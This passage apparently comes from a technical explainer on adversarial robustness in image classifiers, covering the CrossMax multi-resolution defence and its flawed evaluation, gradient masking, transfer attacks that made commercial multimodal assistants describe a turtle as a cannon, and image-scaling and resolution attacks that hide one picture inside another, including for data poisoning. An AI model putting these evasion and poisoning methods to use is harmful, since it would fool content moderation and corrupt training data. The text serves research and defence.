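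Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the network's first layer with one that could read 12 channels, and its last layer with one that matched the new classes. They then trained the whole network for a few more epochs. A small learning rate, which limits how far each training step changes the weights, was essential. Larger rates could also give good accuracy on ordinary pictures, but much less robustness.

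The coarse copies limit an attacker because changes to the fine and coarse copies must share the same small budget, ε. If shrinking averages each block of pixels, one value in the 4-pixel copy is the average of 64 pixels in the original. A pattern that alternates between +ε and −ε averages to zero, so it disappears from that copy. To move the coarse value by the full ε, the attacker has to change all 64 pixels by ε in the same direction, which leaves none of the budget for a fine pattern.

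The √d argument supports the same conclusion, because the same ε moves the output of a neuron that reads only a 4 × 4 image about an eighth as far as it moves the output of a neuron that reads a 32 × 32 image.

But ordinary training doesn't require the network to choose a class only when all four copies support it. The network can learn to rely mostly on the sharpest copy, which is the easiest to attack with a fine pattern.

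### Reading the answer from earlier layers

The second part of the defence uses layer probes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained one on each layer of a ResNet-152, then attacked the network's final answer on 128 pictures. Probe accuracy fell only slightly in most layers but collapsed in the last few. The probability of the attacker's target class rose only in those last few layers. When the attack made the network label a picture of a dog as "car", most layers still contained evidence for a dog.

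They also attacked individual probes. Attacks on early layers mainly affected early layers, and the same was true of middle and late ones. An attack on one layer therefore leaves many others that could still predict the right class.

This separation protects less than it may seem to, because the attacker in each test targeted only one layer. An attacker who knows the defence reads many layers would try to fool them at the same time, as Arnab and colleagues did with several image sizes.

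### CrossMax with three predictors and three classes

Fort and Lakshminarayanan devised a rule called CrossMax to combine the layers' predictions. Averaging the logits would let an attacker raise one layer's logit for the wrong class until it dominated the mean. CrossMax was inspired by Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which limits the influence of an extreme bid.

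Let z(n, c) be the logit that predictor n gives to class c. CrossMax has three steps:

a(n, c) = z(n, c) − max over classes j of z(n, j)

b(n, c) = a(n, c) − max over predictors m of a(m, c)

score(c) = median over predictors n of b(n, c)

The first step shifts each predictor's logits so that the highest is 0, which prevents a predictor from gaining influence by giving every class a high logit. The second compares each predictor's value for a class with the highest value any predictor gave that class. The third ignores extreme values. In this invented example, the picture shows a dog and the attacker has pushed predictor 3 strongly towards "car". Each cell lists the values for dog, car and frog, in that order.

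| Predictor | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, 0 |
| 2 | 6, 4, 1 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −1 |
| 3 (fooled) | 1, 20, 0 | −19, 0, −20 | −19, 0, −16 |

The mean logits are 4.0 for dog, 8.7 for car and 0.7 for frog, so averaging gives "car". The CrossMax scores are 0 for dog, −2 for car and −1 for frog, so CrossMax gives "dog". Frog scores above car even though every predictor ranked it last, because the second step compares each class only with its own best result.

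If more than half of the predictors rank the same class first, that class scores 0, the highest possible CrossMax score. Under the median rule, an attacker therefore has to change the top-ranked class of about half the predictors.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the third-highest value instead of the median for layers, which differ in quality. This makes an attack easier, because fooling three layers is enough to give the wrong class a score of 0, the same as the right class.

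In a test with ten separately trained ResNet-18s and a perturbation limit of 4/255, the full rule kept 22% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Leaving out both subtractions reduced this to 4%, and reversing their order reduced it to 0%.

### The claimed robust accuracies

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the whole defence with a version of AutoAttack designed for networks that use randomness, limiting perturbations to 8/255. The networks in this table had no adversarial training.

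| Version of the defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution network alone | 89.17 | 41.44 | 65.70 | 25.00 |
| CrossMax over its layers | 87.14 | 53.12 | 65.71 | 46.29 |
| CrossMax over three saved copies of the network | 91.06 | 67.97 | 66.63 | 47.66 |
| CrossMax over three layer ensembles | 90.20 | 71.88 | 67.71 | 48.16 |

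For comparison, the paper lists 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100 as the best published results, both from adversarially trained networks. Adding light adversarial training raised the defence's results to 78.13% and 51.28%.

The 71.88% figure comes from only 128 pictures, so chance could easily shift it by 4 points. It also depends on how robust accuracy is counted. The paper describes it as the accuracy when the attacked pictures go back into the network. In a network with random inputs, a new draw of noise can correct a misclassification that the attack had already caused. The paper also lists lower figures for accuracy after each of the two attacks in the test. For the best CIFAR-100 version, accuracy after the second attack was 37.32%, below the best published result rather than above it.

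The third row of the table should also have raised suspicion. The three saved copies come from the last three epochs of a single training run, so they should have nearly the same weaknesses. Yet combining them raised measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 68%, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan called somewhat surprising. It is more likely that CrossMax made the attack less effective than that robustness really rose by 27 points.

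### The independent evaluation

In November 2024, Jie Zhang and colleagues published an attack designed for this defence. They found that its randomness and ensembling caused severe gradient masking, in which successful perturbations still exist but the gradient no longer leads an attacker to them. In their first results, the attack reduced robust accuracy to near zero.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a programming error that made those results too low. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit of 8/255 to the change from the previous round's output instead of the change from the original picture. The total change was about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255. One example had a change of 83/255, which is plainly visible. The team acknowledged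 the mistake when Fort reported it in December 2024.

With the perturbation limit properly enforced, the attack still reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The 11% and 14% are upper bounds on the defence's true robust accuracy. Ordinary networks score about 0% under attacks of this size, so the defence does make attacks somewhat harder, but it is far less robust than the adversarially trained networks it seemed to match.

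### How the standard test overstated robustness

Random inputs make the gradient noisy. Suppose, for illustration, that the random part of the gradient for a typical pixel value is ten times as large as the part that stays the same across draws. With a single draw, the gradient has the right sign for only 54% of the pixel values. PGD follows those signs, so most of its changes cancel out. Averaging the gradient over 100 draws cuts the noise to a tenth and makes 84% of the signs right. An attack that averages over too few draws stops early, and the network appears robust.

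Earlier attacks exploited this weakness in other defences by optimising perturbations over random transformations. AutoAttack's version for random networks also averages over several draws, but it is a standard test with fixed settings, which may not suit a defence with unusually strong noise.

CrossMax makes the gradient less informative in another way. In the example with three predictors, the dog's score is 0 because two predictors rank it first. If the attacker lowers the dog's logit slightly in both, CrossMax still sets each predictor's top class to 0, so the dog's score does not change. The gradient of that score is therefore exactly zero until one of the two predictors ranks another class first, and until then it gives the attacker no sign of progress.

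The car's score of −2 does respond, but only to predictor 2, which supplies the median. With dozens of layers, a small change to the image can change which layer supplies the median. The attacker then follows one layer's gradient at one step and another's at the next, and may lose the progress made on the first.

An attacker can get around this by optimising an easier target, such as the average logit over all the layers, and checking the resulting image against the real defence. This avoids having to differentiate CrossMax. Difficulties of this kind are common in ensembles. At NeurIPS 2022, Yu, Gao and Xu reported that tests using leading attacks considerably overestimated the robustness of ensemble defences.

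Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for gradient masking in a layer ensemble for CIFAR-100. They combined the layers' outputs with a plain mean instead of taking the second-highest value, because a gradient-based attack can follow a mean more easily. Robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. Because it did not collapse, they considered accidental masking very unlikely. But the network had received light adversarial training, which itself provides robustness, and they had not removed the random noise.

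The check was also imprecise. With a plain mean, the first step of CrossMax subtracts the same amount from every class, so it cannot change the predicted label or the attacker's gradient. The difference of about 8 points between robust accuracy with that step alone (48.4%) and with neither step (40.6%) must therefore be chance.

### Fort's reply

Fort argued that Zhang and colleagues had tested a weak version of the defence, taken from a public demonstration notebook. He attacked a stronger version that reads 54 layers of a ResNet-152, with the limit properly enforced, and measured a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a figure he called preliminary. This is higher than the 14% Zhang and colleagues found for the demonstration version, but less than half the 48% in the original paper.

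He also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, he showed two pictures with perturbations of at most 8/255. The perturbations had changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" for one picture and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other. When asked to choose from a short list of classes, the audience mostly gave the same wrong answers as the model. If a perturbation changes what people see, the classifier's answer should change too.

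Two selected examples can't show how often this happens. People may find some CIFAR pictures ambiguous even without a perturbation, so the test needed a second group of people who saw the originals. A proper test would be worth running because the usual benchmarks assume that a change of 8/255 never alters the right answer.

### Coarse inputs and middle layers after the evaluation

Networks that start from coarse images predate this defence. *Top-down networks* (Lelekas, Tömen and colleagues, 2020) reversed the usual order of processing in a CNN. Its networks first process a blurred, shrunken copy of the picture, then enlarge the feature map and merge it with a sharper copy, and repeat this until they reach full resolution. The first layers therefore respond to large regions, and fine detail enters only near the end. On ordinary pictures, these networks were about as accurate as the original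 designs.

The reversed networks usually lost less accuracy from added noise, blur and changes to scattered pixels, but they were no better at handling rotations and shifts. None of the four attacks in the main comparison uses the network's gradient, so the results provide little evidence about PGD. One of the reversed networks also had about 3.5 times as many weights as its counterpart.

In a more informative test, only one of the three resolutions received the perturbed picture, and the other two stayed clean. On CIFAR-10 and on small pictures of clothing, accuracy fell most when the perturbation entered at the highest resolution. On handwritten digits, which contain little fine detail, the middle resolution was the most vulnerable. The coarsest was never the most vulnerable. This supports the idea that coarse copies are harder to disturb, and also suggests why adding them is not enough,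 since the network still receives the sharp copy and an attacker can perturb it.

The finding about middle layers has also held up for ordinary attacks. In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025), an attack cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.2% to 4.9%. Classifying the attacked images from the network's middle layers instead gave up to 46.1%, close to the 50.7% of an adversarially trained network. If a perturbation targets only the final output, a disagreement between layers could therefore serve as a warning, but an attacker who knows about this check can target the middle layers too.

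Other recent defences also combine several predictions but rely less on attacks being hard to carry out. In *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Ballarin and colleagues (2025) add a step to adversarial training that is meant to remove the perturbation from the image. They tested the complete system with attacks designed for randomised defences and report higher robust accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, with a modest loss of accuracy on unperturbed images.

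*CEAR* (2026) avoids the problem of weak attacks by certifying robustness, which means proving that no perturbation below a given size can change the answer. It compares rules for combining the members of an ensemble. On handwritten digits, the geometric median worked best for small perturbations. Like CrossMax, it limits the influence of outliers, which helps when one member is badly fooled but less when all the members are uncertain. For larger perturbations, giving more weight to the most reliable members worked better.

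### Perturbations that look like objects

Adversarial perturbations made against an ordinary network usually look like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that those made against their network often looked like the target class. When they perturbed a picture of a pear towards "apple", the attack drew an edge through the fruit and turned it into two apples. A cloud became the snow on a mountain. In another test, 400 gradient steps from a plain grey square produced recognisable pictures of many classes. The changes to the pear and the cloud could be as large as 128/255, 16 times the limit in the robustness tests.

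They proposed that a network whose adversarial perturbations make sense to people will also be robust. The independent evaluation counts against this, since the perturbations were recognisable and the network was still easy to fool. Another experiment in the original paper also weakens the connection. Fort and Lakshminarayanan obtained recognisable pictures from ordinary, undefended classifiers by changing how the attacker searches. Instead of adjusting each pixel separately, they wrote the perturbation as a sum of parts P(r) at every resolution r from 1 to 224 pixels and optimised all the parts together:

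perturbation = sum over r of enlarge(P(r))

The full-size part could produce any perturbation by itself, so the other parts only change which perturbations the search finds first. Suppose there are just two parts, one with a value for each pixel and one with a value for each block of 8 × 8 pixels, and that enlarging copies each block's value to all 64 of its pixels. The gradient for a block's value is then the sum of the gradients for those pixels.

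If all 64 pixels have the same gradient g, a step of size η changes each pixel by η·g through the fine part and 64·η·g through the coarse part, for a total of 65·η·g. If half the gradients are g and half are −g, the coarse part does not change, and each pixel changes by only η·g in magnitude. Broad shapes therefore grow up to 65 times as fast as pixel-level noise.

The defended network probably produces recognisable perturbations for a similar reason. Its gradient passes back through the shrunken copies, which spreads it evenly over blocks of pixels, so the attack produces broad shapes whether or not the network is robust.

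The search method has held up better than the defence. Attacks made with it on open-source versions of CLIP also worked on commercial systems from 2024. Given a photograph of a sea turtle with changes of up to 30/255, GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus described a cannon, while Gemini Advanced still described a turtle. With changes of up to 20/255, all four described a turtle.

Fort and Whitaker developed the method into an image generator in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025). The formula for a picture with values from 0 to 1 is

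picture = 1/2 + 1/2 · tanh(sum over r of enlarge(P(r)))

The method adjusts all the parts together until several CLIP models score the picture as a match for a text, while the tanh function keeps every value within the permitted range. CLIP was already trained to match pictures with text, and the method needs no separately trained generator. In the example analysed, detail became weaker as it became finer, at about the same rate as in natural photographs.

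*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same technique, starting from a grey picture, to study what a model's internal representations contain. Optimising pixels directly tends to produce patterns that exploit the quirks of one model and have little effect on others. Optimising over several resolutions is more likely to produce shapes that other models and people also recognise.

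## Images that show different things at different resolutions

An image file can show one thing at full size and another when shrunk. One way to make such a file is to hide a second picture in the few pixels that some resizing software reads, since that software ignores the rest. The other is to put one subject in the picture's broad shapes and another in its fine detail, so that people too may see a different subject when the image is shrunk.

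### How resizing can skip pixels

Suppose that software has to reduce this row of eight pixels to two, with brightness on the 0-to-255 scale:

20, 200, 200, 200, 20, 200, 200, 200

Each new pixel stands for four old ones, but its value depends on the resizing method.

| Method | Pixels it reads in each group of four | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | the first | 20, 20 |
| Bilinear with a fixed width | the middle two | 200, 200 |
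| Area averaging | all four | 155, 155 |

The nearest-neighbour method turns a mostly bright row with two dark pixels completely dark. The bilinear method does not read those two pixels, but changing the pixels it does read would distort its output just as easily. Area averaging gives every pixel the same weight, so a few altered pixels have a limited effect.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, describe resizing as a convolution with fixed weights, whose stride is the shrinking factor b. If the kernel is narrower than the stride, it skips pixels. In two dimensions,

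share of pixels read ≤ (kernel width / b)²

When b is 4, the nearest-neighbour method reads one pixel in 16 and the bilinear method reads at most four in 16. For a fixed output size, these shares shrink as the original picture gets larger. Subsampling inside a CNN causes a similar problem, and blurring first helps in both cases.

### A wolf inside a sheep

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, altered a 672 × 224 pixel photograph of a sheep so that it became a picture of a wolf when the deep learning framework Caffe shrank it to 224 × 224. GoogLeNet correctly labelled the shrunken image "white wolf" with 88.9% confidence, exactly as it did when given the wolf picture directly. The attack exploits the resizing step, so it does not depend on which network classifies the resized image.

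The default resizing methods in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch all had this weakness. The researchers also altered 935 pictures from 17 categories so that each would shrink to a sheep, and sent them to four commercial image-recognition services. The Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent services gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top answer every time. Microsoft Azure returned the tag "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the pictures. The companies did not disclose how their services resized images, but the researchers could work it out because only a few methods and sizes are common. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began fixing it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

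A hidden picture appears only when the file is resized to a particular size by a particular method. Cropping or filtering the file first usually spoils it, much as a slight zoom defeats some adversarial perturbations. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless saw a risk for content moderation, where the software may check a different picture from the one users see. They also warned about training data, because a person checking the dataset would see a correctly labelled sheep while the network would learn to call a wolf "sheep". *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) examines this second risk.

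### Which resizing methods resist

Quiring and colleagues inspected the code of three widely used libraries. The table gives the kernel width in source pixels, where b is the shrinking factor.

| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2b |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4b |
| Area averaging | b | b | b |

Two methods with the same name can therefore behave very differently. In library versions from about 2019, Caffe and TensorFlow used a bilinear method with a fixed width by default, while PyTorch used Pillow's, which widens as the image is shrunk more. Defaults can change, so a developer would need to check the version in use.

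Here, a scaling method resists the attack if it makes the hidden picture visible in the large file. With Pillow's bilinear method, the classifier still assigned 87% of the altered pictures to the hidden class, but the 36 people in a viewing test always noticed the hidden picture. With the fixed-width methods in OpenCV and TensorFlow, most viewers noticed nothing once the shrinking factor exceeded 5. The team also designed attacks specifically for area averaging, which changed the classifier's answer every time but largely overwrote the original picture.

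Area averaging can leave traces of the hidden picture that still disturb the classifier. Quiring and colleagues propose instead replacing each pixel that the resizing method reads with the median of its neighbours. This restored the original answer for at least 99.6% of the attacked pictures and changed the answer for only about 1% of unaltered ones. Replacing the pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour is faster but less accurate, changing the answer for 2% to 11% of unaltered pictures, depending on the resizing method.

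Other checks are meant to detect the attack. Xiao and colleagues compared the distribution of brightness before and after resizing. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.96 for an ordinary sheep photograph and 0.50 for the one with a hidden wolf. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2020) uses three checks. One shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and measures how much it has changed.

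### Hiding a perturbation instead of a picture

A defence that stops hidden pictures may still let smaller changes through. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) combined the resizing weakness with ordinary adversarial perturbations. The attacker sees only the label the system returns and has to find a perturbation by repeated queries.

In one experiment, a ResNet-34 with a 224-pixel input classified photographs of faces by whether the mouth was slightly open. The attacker altered either the 224-pixel image or a larger one that OpenCV then shrank with its bilinear method. The table shows the median perturbation after 10,000 queries. Gao and colleagues divide the perturbation's l2 length by the shrinking factor so that, like MSE, it can be compared across image sizes. The last column gives the length before that division.

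| Width of the attacked file | Shrinking factor | l2 divided by the factor | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 1 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| 672 | 3 | 1.73 | 5.19 |
| 1,120 | 5 | 1.03 | 5.15 |

The l2 length hardly changes, while the MSE falls about 9-fold and 26-fold. The resizing method explains these figures almost exactly. At a factor of 3 or 5, the centre of the bilinear kernel falls on one source pixel and its neighbours get no weight, so the software uses only one pixel in 9 or one in 25. The attacker makes the same changes, but they are now scattered among many untouched pixels. The largest change to any single pixel does not shrink, so exploiting the resizing gives the attacker no advantage under l-infinity.

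An attacker has to account for the resizing to benefit from a larger image. On ImageNet images 672 pixels wide, with ResNet-50 and 20,000 queries, the adjusted perturbation was 0.94 for an attack on the small image and 0.82 for an attack on the large image that ignored the resizing. Targeting the pixels that affect the shrunken image reduced it to 0.28.

Gao and colleagues tested five defences designed against hidden pictures, and four left some of the weakness in place. With the median filter, the perturbation was 0.68, still smaller than without any resizing. Turning a sheep into a wolf requires large changes to many medians, so an attacker must alter up to half the pixels around each one. A small perturbation shifts each median only slightly, so fewer pixels have to change. Small perturbations also got past the detection checks, because the difference those checks measure was no larger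 than in ordinary pictures.

The random filter removed the advantage. Averaged over its random choices, it weights all pixels in a neighbourhood equally, much as area averaging does. Because add-on defences can fail in unexpected ways, Gao and colleagues recommend a resizing method that is robust by design. Switching an existing system to such a method can lower accuracy or require retraining, since the network learned from pictures resized in another way. The switch also leaves the network as vulnerable to ordinary perturbations as it was without resizing.

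The combined attack also worked on a commercial service from Tencent. With 3,000 queries for each of 100 pictures, it succeeded within a fixed perturbation limit on 51.7%, compared with 21.8% for the attack on small images. The exact figures are noisy, since the median perturbation for the small images rose between 2,000 and 3,000 queries, when more queries should have lowered it. Still, the gap suggests that the service's resizing gave some pixels much more weight than others. Xiao and colleagues had reported this problem to Tencent at least two years earlier, though the two teams may have tested different products.

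### One subject in the shapes, another in the detail

Better resizing cannot remove the second kind of double content. Consider another row of eight pixels:

110, 90, 110, 90, 60, 40, 60, 40

A row of eight pixels can show fine stripes at full size. If averaging each group of four gives 100 and 50, the smaller row shows a plain step from light to dark. The step was already in the full-size row, but averaging removes the stripes that drew attention away from it.

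Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution Attack*, make whole pictures on this principle. In one example, the large version shows a guitar and the small version a dog. They use Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text. At most steps, their program estimates the noise twice, once for each text, and combines the two estimates:

noise to remove = coarse part of the estimate for "dog" + fine part of the estimate for "guitar"

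The first few steps use only the dog text because the generator sets the broad layout early. The last few use only the guitar text. The program doesn't need access to the classifier and doesn't adjust the picture to any particular network.

The team generated 1,000 pictures at 512 × 512 pixels, 100 for each of ten subjects meant to be seen at the large size, such as a lion, a monkey or a shoe. The subject meant to be seen at the small size was always a dog. They also made a 64 × 64 copy of each picture. The standard software resized both versions to the network's usual input size, so the small copy had less detail but its subject appeared at the same size.

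| Network | Input width | Large version given the large-size label, % | Small copy labelled dog, % | Both, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 68.5 | 71.8 | 40.3–68.5 |
| VGG19 | 224 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 30.1–64.8 |
| DenseNet | 224 | 69.8 | 63.4 | 33.2–63.4 |
| InceptionV3 | 299 | 76.7 | 43.3 | 20.0–43.3 |
| EfficientNet | 384 | 89.6 | 67.3 | 56.9–67.3 |

The last column gives the lowest and highest values possible given the other two columns. Yu and colleagues report a single rate for pictures that succeed at both sizes. This rate can't be a share of all the pictures, as their definition implies it is, because for ResNet-50 it is 71.4%, and only 68.5% of the pictures succeeded at the large size.

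The outputs of other kinds of model also changed with image size. CLIP gave the large-size label for 92.1% of the large versions but "dog" for only 34.9% of the small copies. When asked about the picture's subject, LLaVA-1.5 named the expected one for 71.8% of the large versions and 68.9% of the small copies. The choice of a dog may have helped, because more than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Testing this would require measuring how often networks label ordinary pictures of lions or shoes as dogs after the same loss of detail.

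A variant of the method starts from a photograph of a particular dog and preserves its outline. For ResNet-50, this raised the share of small copies labelled dog to 78.6% but lowered success at the large size to 59.5%. The team also reports that making the pictures at 768 pixels instead of 512 improved the variant's results for all five networks, by 6 to 25 points. However, the 512-pixel figures used in that comparison match those of the basic method. Compared with the variant's own 512-pixel figures, the gain is 26 points for InceptionV3, 11 for EfficientNet, and between −1 and 4 for the other three.

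### What is the correct label?

The correct label for the sheep image with a hidden wolf is clearly "sheep". A person sees a sheep in the large file and would still see one in a 224-pixel copy made with area averaging. The system as a whole is therefore wrong to output "wolf", even though the network classifies its input correctly.

The picture of the guitar and the dog is different, because careful resizing also produces a dog. Yu and colleagues say that their pictures deceive people as well as classifiers, but they report no test with human viewers. If people do see a dog in the small copy, then "dog" is the correct label for it, and each success at both sizes is a pair of correct answers. A network that labeled the small copy "teapot" would count as more robust in the team's measurements, so InceptionV3's low figure of 43.3% is not necessarily a strength.

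The correct label for a photograph can be based on what was in front of the camera. If that was a distant dog, a network that answers "rock" is wrong, even if the picture is so coarse that most people would say the same. A generated image has no such scene. One could label it by what the full-size version shows, since that version contains the most information, but a network that receives only the small copy has little of that information to use. One could also accept both labels, much as the ReaL labels allow more than one answer for photographs with several objects.

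Which label to use depends on what it is for. A moderation service should check a picture at every size users might see, including the thumbnail, so it needs both labels. A program that describes a picture to a blind user should describe the version that other people are looking at.

An experiment could settle whether networks make mistakes on these pictures. Separate groups of people would label copies at several sizes, and a network's answer would count as wrong only if it differed from theirs for the same copy. A network might fail by switching from "guitar" to "dog" at a much larger size than people do. The results for the large versions are weak evidence of this, since the three networks with a 224-pixel input recognised the large-size subject least often and the one with a 384-pixel input most often, although these networks also differ in other ways.

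Yu and colleagues suggest making classifiers more robust by training them further on such pictures. This would first require deciding how to label the small copies. Labelling them "guitar" would train the network to give an answer that contradicts what people see, based on detail that shrinking has mostly removed.
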